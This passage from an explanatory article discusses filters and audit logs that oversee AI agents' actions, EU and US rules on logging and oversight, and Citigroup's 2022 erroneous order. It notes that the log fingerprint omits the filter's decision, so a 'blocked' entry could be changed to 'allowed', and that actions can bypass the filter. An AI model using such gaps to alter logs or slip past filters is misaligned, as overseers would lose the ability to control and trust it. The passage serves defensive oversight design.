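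The chain protects only what goes into the fingerprint. In the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues print, the fingerprint covers the tool call, the agent, the time and the previous fingerprint, but not the filter's decision or the reviewer's name. If the full program works the same way, someone could change "blocked" to "allowed" without breaking the chain. Someone with the secret keys could also alter an entry and rebuild the whole chain. A company can guard against a rebuild by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor.

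In tests, the filter blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had compiled. It wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all six of them database queries whose use of "or" resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

The perfect score on attacks is weak evidence that the filter would stop new ones, because the filter checks for known patterns and the researchers drew the tests from documented techniques. The filter also can't record or stop an action that bypasses it, such as a program contacting a database directly. The researchers didn't test whether the log helped anyone assign responsibility.

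### The intervention rate as a warning sign

Once a log records proposed actions, an owner can calculate the intervention rate, the share of proposals that the filter changes or refuses. A sudden rise is a good reason to look at the agent more closely. If a filter normally trims 4 of an agent's 200 monthly payments and then trims 40 in one month, the agent may be misreading prices, or someone may be feeding it false instructions.

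But the agent may not have changed. If the owner cut the limit from 500 dollars to 300 that month, many ordinary payments would be too large. The owner can check by applying the new limit to the previous month's proposals. If 38 of those were also over 300 dollars, the lower limit explains most of the rise. Retries can inflate the rate too, since an agent that proposes the same forbidden payment ten times adds ten interventions for one mistake.

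The rate also doesn't measure how far each action exceeds the limit. An agent that goes one dollar over the limit 20 times has a higher rate than one that proposes 50,000 dollars twice, though the second is more worrying. Tracking the largest excess as well would be sensible.

A rate of zero can mean the filter is broken. In January 2021, Citigroup staff switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug also disabled the control that caught repeated orders. That May, one client's order turned into about 600 orders per second. The exchange noticed, but the staff who monitored the trading program didn't, because the disabled control raised no alerts. By the time the firm stopped the orders, its system had generated 1,066,493 of them. Regularly sending the filter a harmless test order it should block would reveal this kind of failure.

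If people can override the filter, their overrides need to be counted too. The law firm DLA Piper recommends recording them and analysing the patterns. In August 2020, less than two years before Citigroup's most expensive override, the firm's internal auditors reported that managers in one part of its share-trading business weren't monitoring how often traders overrode warnings.

### What EU law asks for

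The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, but a July 2026 amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The duties will therefore probably cover an agent that decides loan applications but not one that buys chairs.

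Robots often count as machinery, which the amendment moved out of the Act's main rules. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The record-keeping rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. The article doesn't mention proposed and executed actions. But a log of only the clamped payments would probably not serve its purpose, because it would hide the fact that an agent kept proposing dangerous ones.

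Article 14 covers human oversight. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A silent clamp makes the output harder to interpret correctly, because the overseer sees a version that the filter has altered. Stopping the system resembles refusing an action and using a fallback, since the system has to end up in a safe state.

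Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this awareness between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the person who approves an action without reading it usually works for the deployer.

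The European Commission's *Article 26* summary says that deployers must provide competent human oversight and keep logs for at least six months. The logging duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If an outside company runs the filter and keeps its log, the deployer should secure a contractual right to access it, or it may be unable to show what its agent proposed.

### What US brokers must do

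The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, is more specific about what a filter should do. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and specifies that they do so "by rejecting orders". Brokers must also reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and orders that seem to be duplicates.

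The rule may require rejection to avoid disputes over responsibility, though it doesn't state a reason. If a broker cut a customer's order from 10,000 shares to 6,000, the customer would own a position they had never asked for, and the two could argue about who should bear a loss.

The rule also covers cases where one order is split into several. The credit and capital thresholds apply to each customer's total, and the checks for mistakes can cover several orders placed over a short period. A purchasing agent's owner could do the same by setting a daily limit as well as a limit per order.

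The rule clearly makes the broker responsible. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits, review the controls at least once a year and keep a written description of them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. A broker that buys a filter from someone else is still responsible. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the body that oversees US brokers, faults firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked.

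Exchanges sometimes change an order instead of rejecting it, but with the trader's agreement. US rules generally keep an exchange from displaying an offer to buy at a price that matches or exceeds the best offer to sell on another exchange. Suppose a trader will pay up to $10.01 for a share, another exchange has shares for sale at $10.01, and the trader doesn't want the order sent there. With some order types, the exchange displays the order at $10.00 instead. A trader who would rather have the order cancelled can choose a different type.

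The trader consents to this clamping by selecting the rule for that order, knowing beforehand what it does. The change can't make the trader pay more than 10.01, and if the order fails to attract a seller at 10.00, the trader can't reasonably blame the exchange. An owner could give an agent's filter similar permission, for example to reduce orders for printer paper but never for chairs.

### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar order

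On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell 58 million dollars' worth of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the order and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about 7,684 dollars, so the order came to 444 billion dollars.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, traces what happened next in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024):

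| Stage | Number of share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The firm's order system had hard limits, which traders couldn't override, and soft limits, which they could. The hard limits stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single company's stock. A hard limit on the whole basket would have cancelled the entire order, but the London desk didn't have one, although the firm's New York desk had used one since 2013.

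A single pop-up contained 711 warning messages, 65 of them about hard limits, but showed only the first 18 lines. Without scrolling down, the trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. The most useful message, about the size of the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because a data feed was down.

The same fault had also undermined the trader's own check. One field on the screen normally displayed the order's total value, but without the data feed the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected sale of 58 million. A final pop-up correctly showed the remaining total as about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

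In about 14 minutes, the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the amount the trader had intended. A European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The trading program was spreading the orders over the whole day, which left time to cancel them and was the main reason the total wasn't far larger. The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it another £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

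The hard limits worked as intended and blocked more than half of the order by value. The rest was still over 3,000 times the intended size. It was also a poor copy of the index, because the limits had removed the largest orders. As with the paired bet on two oil companies, refusing only some of the orders left a set of orders nobody wanted.

Citigroup had a smaller version of this problem in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares to the firm, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, just before trading closed. They didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards because their monitoring system hadn't linked the two orders. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and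 the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

Clamping the 2022 order would have been better than what happened only if the limit had been low. Reducing the London order to New York's basket limit of 4 billion dollars would have left a sale 69 times the intended size, while refusing it would have left nothing to execute. When an order contains a typing error, nobody can infer from the limit what size the trader wanted.

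Both regulators accepted that the trader made the initial mistake, but they fined the firm for its controls. The FCA criticised the missing basket limit, the high limit on single orders, the design of the pop-up and the monitoring. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement didn't pass on 284 alerts about large orders. A second team, whose software filtered out most of its alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Within two weeks, the firm had introduced a 4-billion-dollar hard limit on baskets in London and cut the limit on single orders from 2 billion dollars to 250 million.

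The trader was human, so the case can't show how an AI agent would respond to warnings. An agent could read all 711 messages in seconds, but it might also trust the false figure of −58,000,000. The trader eventually found the mistake in a separate system that displayed the firm's actual holdings, where the position was minus 800 million dollars and falling instead of the expected plus 1.075 billion. An agent could make the same check if it had access to such a system, but not if a silent filter had altered the figures it received.
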